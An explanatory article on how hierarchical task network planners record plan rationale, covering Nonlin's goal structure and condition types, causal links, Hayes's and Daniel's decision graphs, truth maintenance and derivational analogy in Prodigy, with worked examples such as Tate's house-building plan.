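# Capturing and explaining plan rationale in hierarchical planners

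## What is the rationale of a plan, and what does a list of actions leave out?

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program takes a description of the current state of the world, a goal, and the available actions, and produces a plan. A hierarchical planner does this by breaking a large task into smaller ones until only steps remain that a person or a machine can carry out. Its usual output is a list of those steps. Plan rationale is a record of what each part of the plan is for, what it depends on, and why the planner chose it. Some planners have kept such records since the 1970s, at first because the programs needed them to find and repair plans. A person who has to approve or change someone else's plan can use the same records.

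### From one task to many actions

The standard form of the technique is hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. *HTN planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2015) traces it to NOAH, a 1975 program, and to Nonlin, which Austin Tate wrote at Edinburgh a year later. Roboticists still use it to plan missions (*Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, 2026).

In a hierarchical planner, the smallest unit is the primitive action, a step that an agent can execute directly. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it starts, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. If s is the set of facts true now, action o changes it to (s \ eff⁻(o)) ∪ eff⁺(o), which removes the facts that o makes false and adds those it makes true. An abstract task names something to get done but not how to do it. To carry it out, the planner needs a stored method, which pairs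 one abstract task with a network of smaller tasks. Replacing the task with the network is called decomposition.

*Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (Togarepi, Quenard et al., 2026) gives the definitions now in use. A task network is a triple (T, ≺, α), where T is a set of tasks, ≺ is the set of ordering constraints between them, and α is a function that gives each task its name. A method is a pair (c, tn), where c is an abstract task and tn is the network that replaces it. The planner starts from one abstract task and applies methods until every task in the network is primitive. The resulting network is a solution if the planner reached it by decomposition alone and if every sequence that respects its ordering constraints can be executed from the initial state and reaches the goal, where the problem has one. Each solution has a decomposition tree, with the initial task at the root, the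 primitive actions at the leaves, and the abstract tasks and the methods applied to them in between.

The orderings usually form only a partial order, so some pairs of steps have no fixed sequence. An agent may do the steps in such a pair in either order or at the same time.

Tate (1976), in *Project Planning Using a Hierarchic Non-Linear Planner*, works through a small complete case, the building of a house. The method for "build house" has ten parts. Eight are ordinary building jobs, and the other two, "install services" and "decorate", are abstract tasks with methods of their own. "Decorate" expands into six jobs:

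1. fasten plaster and plasterboard
2. pour basement floor
3. lay finished flooring
4. finish carpentry
5. sand and varnish floors
6. paint

Jobs 1 and 2 must both come before job 3, which is followed by job 4 and then job 5, the varnishing. Painting must come before the varnishing but can otherwise happen at any point. These orderings alone allow ten different sequences, all ending with the varnishing. Nonlin expanded the plan for the whole house into 22 primitive jobs in 20 seconds.

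### What a reader of the list cannot tell

Tate took the house from an introduction to project planning by Wiest and Levy, where it is a table of 22 jobs with durations and immediate predecessors. No job in the table is called "decorate". Suppose a site manager receives those 22 jobs as a plain sequence that includes "pour basement floor". The sequence doesn't show which larger task that job came from. Tate put it under "decorate", but most people would guess that it belongs with the concrete foundations, which are the builder's own job. The mistake could matter, because under this set of methods a client who cancels the decorating to save money also cancels the concrete basement floor.

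The manager also can't tell which later jobs need that floor, because the list leaves out causal links. A causal link records that one step makes true a condition that a later step needs. Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, write it as a triple ⟨s, P, w⟩: step s has the effect P, and step w requires P. In the house plan, causal links run from pouring the basement floor to laying the finished flooring and to installing the air conditioning, which is part of "install services". The list puts the floor before both jobs, but also before many others, including some that have nothing to do with it.

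Keeping the arrows of the partial order preserves only part of the rationale, because an arrow can stand for either of two reasons. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) says that either the earlier action achieves a condition for the later one, or the order prevents one of them from undoing an effect that another step still needs. The house has only the first kind, since no job there undoes another. Tate's block-stacking problem has both. Block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Nonlin's plan is to put A on the table, put B on C, and put A back on B. To someone who sees only the three actions, the first looks like a mistake, because it undoes a part of the goal that was already achieved. It is there to clear the top of B, which can't be moved with A on it. The second action has to precede the third for the other reason, since putting A back any earlier would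 cover B again.

A plain sequence can also contain orderings that have no reason at all. Togarepi and colleagues give the example of a firefighting plan that sends the ground crew before the helicopter only because a list must put something first. They took sequential plans for 71 benchmark problems and removed every ordering that neither a method nor the actions themselves required. (Two actions require an order if the earlier supplies a fact that the later needs, or if the later destroys a fact that the earlier supplies or needs.) The average number of orderings per plan fell from 133.9 to 120.5. They removed more than a quarter of the orderings in the satellite operations domain and none in another domain. Both of their algorithms need the decomposition tree as an input to know which orderings the methods imposed, so someone who has only the sequence cannot identify those orderings.

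Third, a list of actions leaves out the other ways the planner could have done the task. Nonlin accepts several methods for the same task and treats the choice between them explicitly, but Tate notes that no task in the house domain has more than one, so "decorate" can't illustrate this. *Hierarchical Task Networks* (2019), a university lecture, gives a simple example in which the task is to travel from x to y and the methods are to take a taxi, walk or fly. A finished plan might consist of calling a taxi, riding in it and paying the driver. A reader can't tell from those three actions that walking was possible, or whether the planner didn't choose it because of the distance or because the taxi method happened to come first in the file. Anyone checking the plan would want to treat those two explanations very differently.

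Current work differs in how much of this it keeps. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) defines a plan as only a list of primitive tasks, whereas Togarepi and colleagues count the decomposition tree as part of the solution. According to the *Proceedings of the Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Track* (2023), entrants in the 2023 International Planning Competition had to output a hierarchical plan in a fixed format so that a program could verify it. The 2020 competition had asked for the decomposition steps for the same purpose, and a paper in the *Proceedings of the 4th ICAPS Workshop on Hierarchical Planning (HPlan 2021)* (2021) remarks that tracking them causes technical problems for the planners. The tree makes up for the first loss, since it links every step to its parent task. A reader who also has the actions' preconditions and effects can work out much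 of the second. The tree helps little with the third, because it shows which method the planner applied and the domain description lists the alternatives, but neither gives the reason for the choice.

### Causality, dependencies and decisions

Polyak and Tate start from David Wilkins's definition of plan rationale. In a 1988 book, Wilkins described it loosely as "why the plan is the way it is". More exactly, he said it should encode why each node (a step or goal) is in the plan, how nodes group into subplans that achieve a goal, how long a particular goal has to stay true, and how the levels of abstraction connect.

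The list reflects the needs of a working program. Wilkins had built SIPE, a planner that also monitored the execution of its plans. *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1985) explains where SIPE stored a plan's rationale. Some links specified how long each achieved condition had to last. Special nodes marked the facts that a part of the plan assumed, and vertical links joined each step to the more general one above it. When something unexpected happened, SIPE used these links and nodes to find the parts of the plan that the event had damaged, and often kept the rest.

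Wilkins's four tasks all concern the plan as it stands. None requires a record of the options the planner rejected, though a person checking the plan may well want to know about them. Polyak and Tate's division of rationale into causality, dependencies and decisions allows for such a record. They fit Wilkins's tasks to these categories, placing the reason a node is present under causality, the connection between levels under dependencies, the grouping of nodes under decisions, and the time for which a goal must stay true under both causality and dependencies. The fit is a little rough, and they say themselves that the categories overlap, but the division is still useful because each category covers something an auditor would ask about.

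Causal rationale explains what a step is for. From "pour basement floor", an auditor can follow the causal links forward to the flooring and the air conditioning, and the tree upward to "decorate" and "build house". If a step has no link forward and no parent that requires it, the auditor has reason to question it.

To work out what else in the plan a change would affect, the auditor needs the dependencies. A causal link joins one step to another through a fact, while a dependency, in the sense that matters most for replanning, joins a part of the plan to the choice that introduced it. In the journey example, once the planner has chosen to fly, the ticket and the trips to and from the airport all depend on that choice. If the airline cancels the flight, those parts no longer serve a purpose, but whatever the planner added for other reasons can stay. Without a record of these dependencies,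 a planner that has to undo an early choice may discard everything it did afterwards, including work that is still valid, and do it again.

To understand why a plan does something one way and not another, the auditor needs a record of each decision that includes the issue, the alternatives, and the criteria for and against each alternative. Polyak and Tate found in 1998 that researchers had given this kind of rationale the least attention. In their worked example, the program chooses what to work on next by taking the first item in its queue, and the record lists that as the criterion. It is a poor reason, but seeing it lets the auditor know that the program didn't weigh the alternatives.

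Polyak and Tate also cite some evidence that people who plan together exchange much more than actions. In a study by Gross, Allen and Traum (1993), pairs of people made a plan by talking over a microphone, and no pair simply conveyed it as a set of actions. They stated goals and relevant facts, objected to each other's proposals and asked for clarification. A second study found that only a small part of the talk concerned adding or refining actions. The people in these studies were making a plan rather than checking an existing one, so the studies support the auditor's case only indirectly, but an auditor who receives only the list of actions sees none of this discussion.

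### The motorcade

*Planners' Workbench*, an October 1981 RAND Corporation paper by Barbara Hayes-Roth, Frederick Hayes-Roth, Norman Shapiro and Keith Wescourt, gives an example of what is lost when only the final plan is kept. People made the plan in this example, not an HTN planner, but the loss is the same. A dispatcher at an earth-moving company in Santa Monica has to send a bulldozer to a road junction in the San Fernando Valley. The plan for this destination in the company's catalogue is to take the coastal route, or to go inland if school is out and the day is sunny. It is a Friday morning, and the dispatcher knows that President Reagan's motorcade will travel up the Pacific Coast Highway, as it does most Fridays.

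The dispatcher has to decide whether the motorcade affects the plan. The catalogue entry mentions schools and sunshine but not motorcades. The dispatcher did not write the entry and doesn't know the assumptions behind it, so must either rely on intuition or plan the route from scratch.

Hayes-Roth and colleagues then give a conversation that might have produced the plan. The people who made the plan preferred the coast only if it was the more efficient route, which it was as long as traffic on the highway was normal. People driving to the beach made the traffic heavy, and they drove there on sunny days when school was out. The catalogue contains only fragments of the first and last of these four propositions and omits the two that mention traffic. With all four, the dispatcher's problem is easy to solve. Motorcades also make traffic heavy, and this one comes on Fridays, so the plan needs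 another exception for going inland on Fridays.

The amended plan could cause the same problem if the company again files only the result. A later dispatcher would find a rule about Fridays but no mention of the motorcade that prompted it, and might keep sending bulldozers inland every week after the President had stopped coming.

The paper's second case shows what happens to a plan's rationale when an assumption changes. The original planners had assumed that travel time was the main cost. Suppose that fuel prices rise and fuel becomes the main cost instead. The catalogued plan mentions neither travel time nor fuel. The researchers had entered the full rationale into an experimental program called WAND. When they set the assumption about travel time to false, the program no longer counted either route as efficient, and whether the plan met its goal became unsettled. The bulldozer could still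 drive up the coast, but the argument for sending it that way no longer held.

The example is invented, and Hayes-Roth and colleagues call it "much over-simplified". They measured no savings of time or money. They concede that a clever dispatcher who knew the coast road might guess from the plan alone that traffic was the real concern. They reply that most organisations' plans take weeks or months to prepare and draw on memos, studies and simulations by many people. The people who have to change such a plan, they add, typically did not make it.

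## How did planners record what each step was for?

The first planning programs that recorded the reasons for their steps used those reasons to correct their own mistakes. HACKER, which Gerald Sussman built at MIT in the early 1970s, wrote small programs for stacking blocks with a hand that could lift one block at a time. Sussman (1973), in *Progress Report -- Teaching of Procedures*, explains that HACKER put comments into the code it wrote. A SETUP comment marked code that prepared for a later step, and a CODE-FOR comment named the goal a piece of code was meant to achieve. After the code achieved a subgoal, a PROTECT statement guarded that subgoal until the others were done.

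In Sussman's example, the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. HACKER's first program puts A on B, protects that fact, and then tries to put B on C. The hand can't lift B while A sits on it, and moving A breaks the protection. Working back from the error, HACKER finds that B must be clear before the hand can lift it, and that any way of clearing B would break the same protection. The fault must therefore lie in the order of the two subgoals, so HACKER swaps them. Sussman had not yet coded this part when he wrote the report. Protection also determined which blocks the program could push aside. A surface counted as cluttered if it held blocks that were there for no reason, which in practice meant that no program was protecting their position. According to Polyak and Tate, Sussman called this combined knowledge of conditions, effects and intentions "teleology".

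Austin Tate adopted the analysis of protection violations for INTERPLAN, a planner that built each plan as a single sequence of steps. In *Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver* (1975), he used a record of the purpose of each achieved goal to guide the search.

NOAH, Earl Sacerdoti's planner of the same year, left steps unordered unless there was a reason to order them. *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (Sacerdoti, 1975) calls the resulting structure a procedural net. Since many steps could happen in any order, NOAH had to find those that would interfere with each other. It kept a table of multiple effects, which listed every fact that more than one step made true or false. If two unordered steps had opposite effects on the same fact, NOAH put them in order.

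The table did not record whether any step needed the fact. Tate explains that when NOAH added a step to achieve something for a later step, it kept all the new step's effects in force until the later one. Suppose that the crew who put up scaffolding also leave their van in front of the house. NOAH would preserve the van's position for as long as some later step needed the scaffolding, and would treat a parallel step that drove the van away as a conflict. With enough such conflicts, NOAH could fail to find a legal order for a workable plan. Tate (1983), in *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN*, adds that the problem was worst in realistic domains, where actions have many effects. Tate wrote NOAH's successor and may be biased, but his criticism follows directly from how the table worked.

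### Nonlin's goal structure

Nonlin kept a table of effects too, but added a second table, the goal structure, for the facts that steps need. Each entry holds the type of the condition, the fact, the value it must have (true or false), the step that needs it, and a list of contributors, any one of which could supply it. In Tate's example from a house-building plan, the type is "supervised", the fact "scaffolding erected", the value true, the step number 6, and the list of contributors [4]. This means that step 4 puts up the scaffolding and step 6 needs it. The entry also defines a range, from step 4 to step 6, over which the scaffolding has to stay up.

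Nonlin writes an entry for a condition when it adds the step that has that condition. For some types of condition, it fills in the contributors at once, and for others it can wait until the rest of the plan is complete. A contributor can be a step or a fact, with 0 standing for a fact that is always true and −1 for a fact from the initial situation. If a goal is already true when the planner reaches it, Nonlin marks it as a "phantom", adds no action, and records what made the goal true.

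When Nonlin decomposes a step, the last of the smaller steps takes over the old number. If step 4 turns into "deliver poles", "assemble frame" and "fit boards", then "fit boards" becomes step 4, so the entry that lists 4 as the contributor stays correct without any rewriting.

The block-stacking plan from the previous section shows how the goal structure separates needed effects from side effects. The plan puts A on the table, puts B on C, and puts A back on B. Three of the fifteen entries in its finished goal structure list the first action as the contributor. They record that B's top must be clear when the hand moves B, that it must be clear when A comes back, and that A must be on the table when the last action picks it up. The first action also takes A off B. No entry mentions that effect, so the last action can undo it, and the van in front of the house would have no entry either.

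To see how Nonlin uses a range, add to the scaffolding example an invented step 9, which takes the scaffolding down and has no fixed order relative to steps 4 and 6. Step 4 must precede step 6, which leaves three possible sequences:

- 9, 4, 6
- 4, 9, 6
- 4, 6, 9

Only the middle one leaves step 6 without scaffolding. Nonlin can exclude it by adding one ordering, either step 9 before step 4 or step 6 before step 9. Either ordering keeps the scaffolding up over the whole range and restricts the plan no more than necessary.

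The general rule is that the range over which a fact must be true can't overlap the range over which it must be false, so one must end before the other starts. No later step needs the effect of step 9 yet, so its range is only the step itself. If a step 12, say landscaping, needed the scaffolding gone, the second range would run from 9 to 12, and the two choices would be to put 12 before 4 or 6 before 9. If no later step needs either effect, both ranges are single steps and Nonlin adds no ordering.

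Orderings already in the plan may rule out one of the choices. A realistic dismantling step would require the scaffolding to be standing. If only step 4 could supply standing scaffolding, step 9 would have to come after step 4, and so after step 6 as well. Where both choices were legal, Nonlin tried one and kept the other in case the first failed. NOAH considered only one and could not return to the other, so it could not solve some simple block problems.

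A list with several contributors gives the planner more options. If a second crew also put up scaffolding that step 6 could use, Nonlin could drop step 4 from the list and leave step 9 where it was.

### Who has to supply each condition

The person who described the domain supplied the type at the front of each entry. Nonlin's input language, Task Formalism, lets experts write methods (called schemas) for their own trades without knowing the details of anyone else's. Each schema lists its smaller steps, their order, and the conditions they need. Tate later described the person writing a schema as a "manager" who has some resources and has to rely on other people for the rest.

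A supervised condition is the manager's own responsibility. An unsupervised condition is one that the manager needs but somebody else must bring about. Tate's example is a carpet layer, who has to get the carpet to the site but expects to find floorboards already there. The full schema for "decorate" has five supervised and six unsupervised conditions:

| Job in "decorate" | Supervised (supplied by another job in the schema) | Unsupervised (supplied from outside) |
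|---|---|---|
| 1. Fasten plaster and plasterboard | none | rough plumbing, rough wiring and air conditioning installed |
| 2. Pour basement floor | none | drains installed |
| 3. Lay finished flooring | plastering finished (job 1), basement floor laid (job 2) | none |
| 4. Finish carpentry | flooring finished (job 3) | none |
| 5. Sand and varnish floors | carpentry finished (job 4), painted (job 6) | none |
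| 6. Paint | none | plumbing finished, kitchen equipment installed |

Each of the five orderings in the "decorate" schema has a matching supervised condition that gives the reason for it. The unsupervised conditions add orderings that the decorator never wrote down. Plastering (job 1) has to wait for the air conditioning, and the "install services" schema makes the air conditioning wait for the basement floor (job 2), so job 2 must come before job 1. Painting also has to wait for the finished plumbing and kitchen equipment, which both wait for the finished flooring. The decorator's own orderings allowed ten sequences. The conditions from both schemas reduce these to two, which differ in whether carpentry or painting comes first. A site manager who asked why the plasterers were idle could use the table to trace the delay to the basement floor.

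The third type of condition, usewhen (called "holds" in the 1976 report), determines whether a schema applies at all. "Decorate" has no usewhen condition, but one schema in the block-stacking domain needs one. That schema clears a block by moving away whatever is on top, and its usewhen condition requires that something is on top. If this were an ordinary goal, the planner might put a block on top just to take it off again. Tate also mentions a house-building method that is not worth trying for a building of more than five storeys.

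Because a usewhen condition removes options before the planner considers them, a badly chosen one can rule out good plans. Gregg Collins and Louise Pryor argued that most planners misused such filters. In *The Use of Condition Types to Restrict Search in an AI Planner*, Tate, Drabble and Dalton (1994) reject most of this critique, but they accept that a change to the available actions can invalidate a filter and that domain writers often find it hard to choose the right condition type without throwing away valid plans. The record doesn't show which options were removed, because the goal structure has entries for usewhen conditions that succeeded but none for the conditions of a schema that failed the test and never entered the plan.

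### How "supervised" changed its meaning

In 1977, Tate wrote that only "supervised" conditions could cause the planner to add further steps. The Edinburgh group later split this idea into two, and in 1998 Polyak and Tate explained "supervised" as meaning that the planner may not add any new action.

In Nonlin's block-stacking schemas, "the top of B is clear" appears as a separate goal node before the action that needs it. A supervised condition on the action lists this node as its contributor. If B is already clear, the goal becomes a phantom. If not, Nonlin looks for a schema that can clear B and adds its steps to the plan. The goal node lets the planner add those steps, while the supervised condition records how long their result has to last. Since the two always come together in these schemas, Tate described them as one thing.

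By 1983 he preferred to think of goal nodes as "achieve" preconditions. O-Plan2, a later Edinburgh planner, removed goal nodes and made "achieve" a separate condition type, the only one for which the planner may add new actions as subgoals. A "supervised" condition now only protects an effect that the schema already provides, either through one of its steps or something lower in that step's decomposition.

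Tate and colleagues justify the new type by pointing to an ordering limit in Nonlin. A Nonlin goal node was part of the decomposition of a larger task, so any action that achieved it had to come after that task started. If a carpet layer needed a special tool, Nonlin could not add a trip to fetch it before the carpet job began. An "achieve" condition has no such limit unless the domain writer sets one.

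The change does not affect "decorate", where every supplier is already a job in the schema, but it matters to anyone who reads older plans alongside newer ones. In a Nonlin table, a supervised entry may lead to a step that the planner added because the condition was false. In an O-Plan2 plan, such a step belongs to an "achieve" condition, and a supervised entry leads to something the schema's author provided for.

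### Guarding less, and guarding one supplier

David Wilkins's SIPE was also a reaction to NOAH. Someone writing a SIPE operator could name the important effect of a subplan, the main goal it was meant to achieve. According to Tate, SIPE then looked for conflicts only over that effect, which he called "probably a move too far in the other direction".

In the block problem, for example, an operator might give clearing B as the only rationale for putting A on the table. The last action also requires A to be on the table, but a planner that checks only the stated rationale would not detect a parallel step that moved A elsewhere. Nonlin records each effect that a later step uses, whether or not it was the main reason for the action. This requires domain writers to state their conditions precisely, although Task Formalism could fill in the common ones automatically.

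Tate was describing the SIPE of 1983. Its successor, SIPE-2, moved closer to the Edinburgh scheme, and by 1994 Tate and colleagues could match the types almost one for one, with Wilkins checking the comparison:

| Role of the condition | Nonlin | O-Plan2 | SIPE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests whether a method applies | usewhen | only use if | precondition |
| Relies on another part of the plan | unsupervised | unsupervised | external |
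| Protects an effect until a later step has used it | supervised | supervised | protect-until |
| Allows the planner to add new actions | goal node | achieve | goal |

Later partial-order planners used a simpler record. SNLP, which David McAllester and David Rosenblitt described in 1991, stores causal links, the triples ⟨s, P, w⟩ from the previous section. The scaffolding entry becomes ⟨4, scaffolding erected, 6⟩, and step 9 threatens this link as it threatened Nonlin's range. The main difference is that a link records one supplier, while a goal structure entry can list several. If two crews had put up usable scaffolding and one of them cancelled, Nonlin's entry would still have a contributor. SNLP's link would be broken if it recorded the crew that cancelled, even though the plan could still work. But a reader of the link knows exactly which crew the plan relies on. The triple also has no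 place for a condition type, so it doesn't show whether the supplier belongs to the same trade.

### What an auditor can read from the table

To find out what a step is for, an auditor looks for the entries that list it as a contributor. If there are none, the step may be unnecessary, and Tate suggests removing such steps from a finished plan. The entries whose contributors lie outside the plan show what the plan assumes about the world. The block-stacking plan assumes four facts about the starting position (A is on B, B is on the table, and the tops of A and C are clear) and one permanent fact, that the table has room. If someone has put a fourth block on C since the planner ran, the auditor can see which action will fail.

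Orderings that only prevent interference are harder to explain from the table. For example, no entry connects "put B on C" with "put A back on B". To work out why their order matters, the auditor has to notice that B must stay clear until the hand has moved it, then check the separate table of effects to find that putting A back covers B.

The table also keeps no history. In the same problem, Nonlin at first recorded the goal "A on B" as a phantom, since A was on B from the start. When the plan turned out to require moving A, Nonlin dropped that entry, turned the phantom back into a goal and planned for it. The finished table shows only that the last action puts A on B, so an auditor would not learn that the plan had at first left A in place.

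The table has no entries for "compute" conditions, which call an outside calculation or database and which Nonlin evaluates when it chooses a schema. If a calculation of load or distance decided whether a method was suitable, the table doesn't show it. The table also omits the alternatives Nonlin didn't try, which were kept elsewhere. Lesley Daniel later added a decision graph to connect choices with the parts of the plan that depended on them.

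The table also contains no justification for the domain description it comes from. An auditor can see that varnishing needs "painted" to be true, but not why the decorator thinks so. The decorator might want to keep paint off fresh varnish, or the firm might just have always worked this way. If the decorator is wrong, the plan will delay varnishing unnecessarily, even though the recorded reason for the delay is clear and consistent.

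### Watching the conditions during execution

The people or machines that carry out the plan can also use a range to know when to watch for a fact becoming false. Many execution systems check only an action's preconditions just before it starts and its effects just after it ends. If a storm blows down the scaffolding two days before step 6, such a system won't detect the problem until the workers arrive.

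Reece and Tate (1994), in *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure*, propose a way to find out sooner. The planner sends the execution agent the actions, their order and records from its causal structure. Each record has a reference tag, the fact, its required value, the step that needs it and the steps that can supply it. The agent turns every record into a protection monitor. The paper's example, a plan for moving people between towns on a fictional island, has 23 monitors. The records leave out the condition type, so the agent can't tell what was responsible for satisfying each condition.

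A monitor starts out inactive, becomes active when execution reaches its range, and expires when execution passes the end of it. Whenever new information changes the agent's model of the world, the agent compares the new value of the fact with the value required by each active monitor. It ignores a mismatch if some contributor has yet to run, because the fact may still become true. If a contributor ran and failed to produce its effect, another part of the agent deals with the failure. Otherwise something outside the plan has interfered, and the agent has three options. It can restore the fact with another action, such as putting the scaffolding up again, though this may disturb other ranges. It can request a repair from the planner if there is enough time. If there isn't, it can abandon the whole task and free the resources for other work.

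The same records can protect a partly approved plan. Suppose a commander has authorised the first phase of an operation but not the second. The planner can send the first phase for execution with records of which second-phase steps need its results. The agent then guards those results while the decision on the second phase is pending.

Reece and Tate describe a design but report no trials, so it is unknown how much warning the monitors would give in practice. The main weakness they identify is that the monitors do no sensing of their own and react only to changes in the agent's model of the world. If no sensor or person reports that the scaffolding has fallen, the monitor gives no warning, and the agent learns of the loss no earlier than it would have without a monitor.

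## How did planners record their decisions, and what did the record allow?

A goal structure connects steps to the conditions they supply, but not to the choices that brought them into the plan. A planner needs to trace steps back to those choices when a choice turns out badly, such as a method that can't work on this site or an ordering that makes a later step impossible.

The simplest way to recover is chronological backtracking. At each choice, the planner saves the options it didn't take. When it gets stuck, it goes back to the latest choice that still has an option left, discards everything it has done since, and tries again. As Polyak and Tate explain, this can throw away sound work. Suppose a planner picks a method for the roof of a house, works out the plumbing, and then finds that the roof method is impossible. Backtracking to the roof discards the plumbing too, even though the plumbing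 never depended on the roof. Before it returns to the roof choice, the planner may also try every other plumbing layout, none of which can fix the roof.

### Hayes's decision graph

*A Representation for Robot Plans* (Hayes, 1975) proposed that a plan's representation should reflect the process that produced the plan. Hayes demonstrated the idea with a program that planned journeys by public transport and simulated carrying them out. Croft's Edinburgh thesis, *Choices Made by a Planner* (1984), describes the program's two linked structures. One is a plan tree made of j-nodes (for "journey"), with the whole journey at the root and particular trains and boats at the tips. The other is a decision graph, with a d-node for each decision. Each j-node points to the decision that introduced it, and each d-node points to the j-nodes it introduced and to the later decisions that depend on it.

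To withdraw a decision, the program follows three steps:

1. Remove the j-nodes that the decision introduced.
2. Remove the decision itself from the graph.
3. Withdraw every decision that depends on it in the same way.

Whatever these steps don't reach stays in the plan, even if the planner added it later than the faulty decision.

Polyak and Tate report a case from Hayes's work in which a robot has to push two boxes together in a world of four rooms and four doors. After the robot carries out step j4, Door1 turns out to be locked, which makes step j5 impossible. The program drops j4, which is finished, and looks up the decision responsible for j5, d2. It then follows pointers from d2 to the other parts of the plan that depended on it. The program withdraws j5, j6, j7, d2 and d3 and keeps the rest of the plan. The planner then only has to replace the missing part, perhaps by sending the robot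 to Room2 through Room4.

Croft retells a longer example, a journey from London to Paris for someone who has ruled out flying. The plan is to take the 16.00 train to Dover, the 18.00 boat to Calais, and the 08.02 train to Paris the next morning. Before the traveller sets out, the railway cancels the 16.00 train. The program withdraws the three departure times and starts again from the choice of boat. It keeps the decisions to cross from Dover to Calais and to take a train on each side. The new plan uses a 16.30 train, a 19.00 boat and a 21.00 train from Calais.

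The program can restart in the right place because each d-node also stores the function that made the decision and the j-node that the function was working on. If there is no alternative at that point, the program moves up to the parent j-node and withdraws the decision that led to it. When a decision depends on several earlier ones, it isn't obvious which to reconsider, and Hayes had no general answer. In the travel program, the designer ranked the types of decision, so the program would try a different time before a different route.

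### Daniel's version for Nonlin

Hayes used the graph to repair plans that failed during execution. Lesley Daniel added one to Nonlin to deal with failures while the plan was still being built. In *A retrospective on the "Planning: A Joint AI/OR Approach" Project*, Daniel and Tate explain that hierarchical planners particularly need such a graph because they commit to a rough plan before working out the details. Rough plans are inaccurate, so some high-level decisions prove wrong only after a lot of detailed work.

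Daniel's graph records two kinds of choice, which method to use to decompose a task and which ordering link to add to remove a conflict between steps. Croft counts a third, for links that let a step already in the plan achieve a goal. The node for a decomposition points to the task, the decision that introduced it, the new steps and any later decisions that followed from those steps. The node for an ordering link points to the link, the step that needs a condition, the step that achieves it and the step that would undo it.

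In the scaffolding example from the previous section, step 4 puts the scaffolding up, step 6 uses it and step 9 takes it down. If Nonlin puts step 6 before step 9, the decision graph has a node for that ordering, but the goal structure has no entry for it. The node points to all three steps, so a reader can work out why the scaffolding has to stay up until step 6 is done.

Suppose Nonlin has to withdraw the method that introduced step 9. It removes the steps and links that depend on that method, puts the original task back in their place, and attaches any remaining links to it. It also removes the ordering between steps 6 and 9, which might otherwise have stayed in the plan with no reason behind it. Nonlin then updates its tables of effects and conditions. If a condition elsewhere has lost its only contributor, the planner has to achieve that condition some other way. It then checks for new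 conflicts, because steps that the old links kept apart may now interfere.

Two kinds of failure can set this off. A network is infeasible if one step undoes a condition that another needs and no legal ordering can prevent it. It is inefficient if it costs too much or takes too long. Daniel and Tate give the total cost of a plan P as

C = Σ cᵢ + kT,

where the sum runs over the jobs in P, cᵢ is the cost of job i, T is the duration in days and k is the overhead cost per day. For a power station under repair, k is the extra cost of generating the electricity somewhere less efficient, so it may be higher for a modern nuclear station than for an old coal-fired one. According to Croft, the system responds to a high cost by finding cheaper versions of jobs that have time to spare. If the plan takes too long, it finds faster versions of the jobs that determine the finishing date.

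The pointers Daniel and Tate list don't include any of these costs. If the planner picked an expensive method because it saved three days, the graph would show the method and everything that depended on it, but not the three days saved.

There is little evidence of how much work the graph saved. Croft judges it "almost certainly" a considerable improvement on backtracking, but gives no measurements. The project's large practical application, the overhaul of power-station turbines, did not test the graph. Those plans had about 750 nodes at the most detailed level, but the user decided which components to overhaul and how, no task had alternative methods, and each conflict had only one solution. The planner had no choices to make, so Daniel and Tate found that it didn't need a decision graph.

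### Truth maintenance

Polyak and Tate credit the early work on dependencies in plans with inspiring truth maintenance systems, which apply the same idea to beliefs of any kind. Such a system stores each belief with its justification, the other beliefs that support it. If C rests on A and B, and the program gives up B, it must also give up C unless something else supports C. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, used these justifications to trace a belief back to the assumptions it depends on. This allows dependency-directed backtracking, in which a program that reaches a contradiction revises one of the assumptions that caused it and keeps unrelated later work. Hayes and Daniel had built this into particular planners, while Doyle's version worked in any domain.

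Jon Doyle later criticized how these systems worked. In *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities* (1990), Doyle and Wellman argue that recording reasons is only a first step toward efficient replanning. The justifications identify the assumptions behind a conflict, but the systems of the time chose which assumption to give up without any information about which choice would be better. After a small change, they could also recheck every item in a large plan. Programmers had to register every inference that might ever need revision, which was so burdensome that people whose software included these systems often didn't use them.

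Doyle and Wellman would revise part of a plan only where the benefit is worth the effort. In their example, a manufacturer brings parts from San Diego to Los Angeles and flies them on to Detroit. If a delay in San Diego makes the planner send similar parts from San Francisco instead, it doesn't need to revise the Los Angeles part of the plan, as long as the parts arrive with the right shipping orders.

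The paper also proposes recording the type of reason for every decision. A planner might add a constraint because plans without it are provably worse, because the plan can't be executed otherwise, because the executing system needs the detail, or by default. A reader would learn far more from this than from a decision graph, since a default is much easier to challenge than a proof. But the design is preliminary, and the paper reports no trials.

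### Replaying old decisions in Prodigy/Analogy

Planners could also use a record of decisions to solve new problems. Carbonell proposed this in 1983 under the name derivational analogy. The program goes through the old decisions again and checks whether the reasons for each one still hold, instead of copying the old plan and adjusting it. *Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY* (Veloso and Carbonell, 1993) describes a version called Prodigy/Analogy, built on Prodigy, a planner developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Prodigy picks an action that would achieve a goal, and any preconditions of that action that aren't yet true become further goals. An HTN planner instead uses methods to decompose tasks.

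Once Prodigy/Analogy has solved a problem, it keeps the successful sequence of decisions, with notes on each. The notes cover:

- the goal or action it chose
- the alternatives, and whether it left them untried or found that they failed
- the reason for the choice, in a slot labelled "why"
- the goal or action that the choice was meant to serve

A "why" slot may point to a rule, advice from the user, or an earlier case. It may also record that the choice was arbitrary.

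Veloso and Carbonell illustrate this with a rocket that has to carry two objects from A to B and can't fly back. On its first attempt, the planner loads one object and turns to moving the rocket. It then can't load the second object, because the rocket is no longer at A. The planner backs up and works on the second object first. The record of that decision lists moving the rocket as an alternative that failed, along with the cause.

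When the program later has to move four objects, it replays this record. Each time it is about to repeat the decision to move the rocket, it checks whether the old cause of failure still applies, so it doesn't move the rocket until everything is aboard. The four-object problem took an average of 117.5 seconds from scratch and 7.75 seconds with the record of the two-object problem. Solving the two-object problem took only 4.5 seconds, so solving both problems in turn was much faster than solving the four-object problem from scratch.

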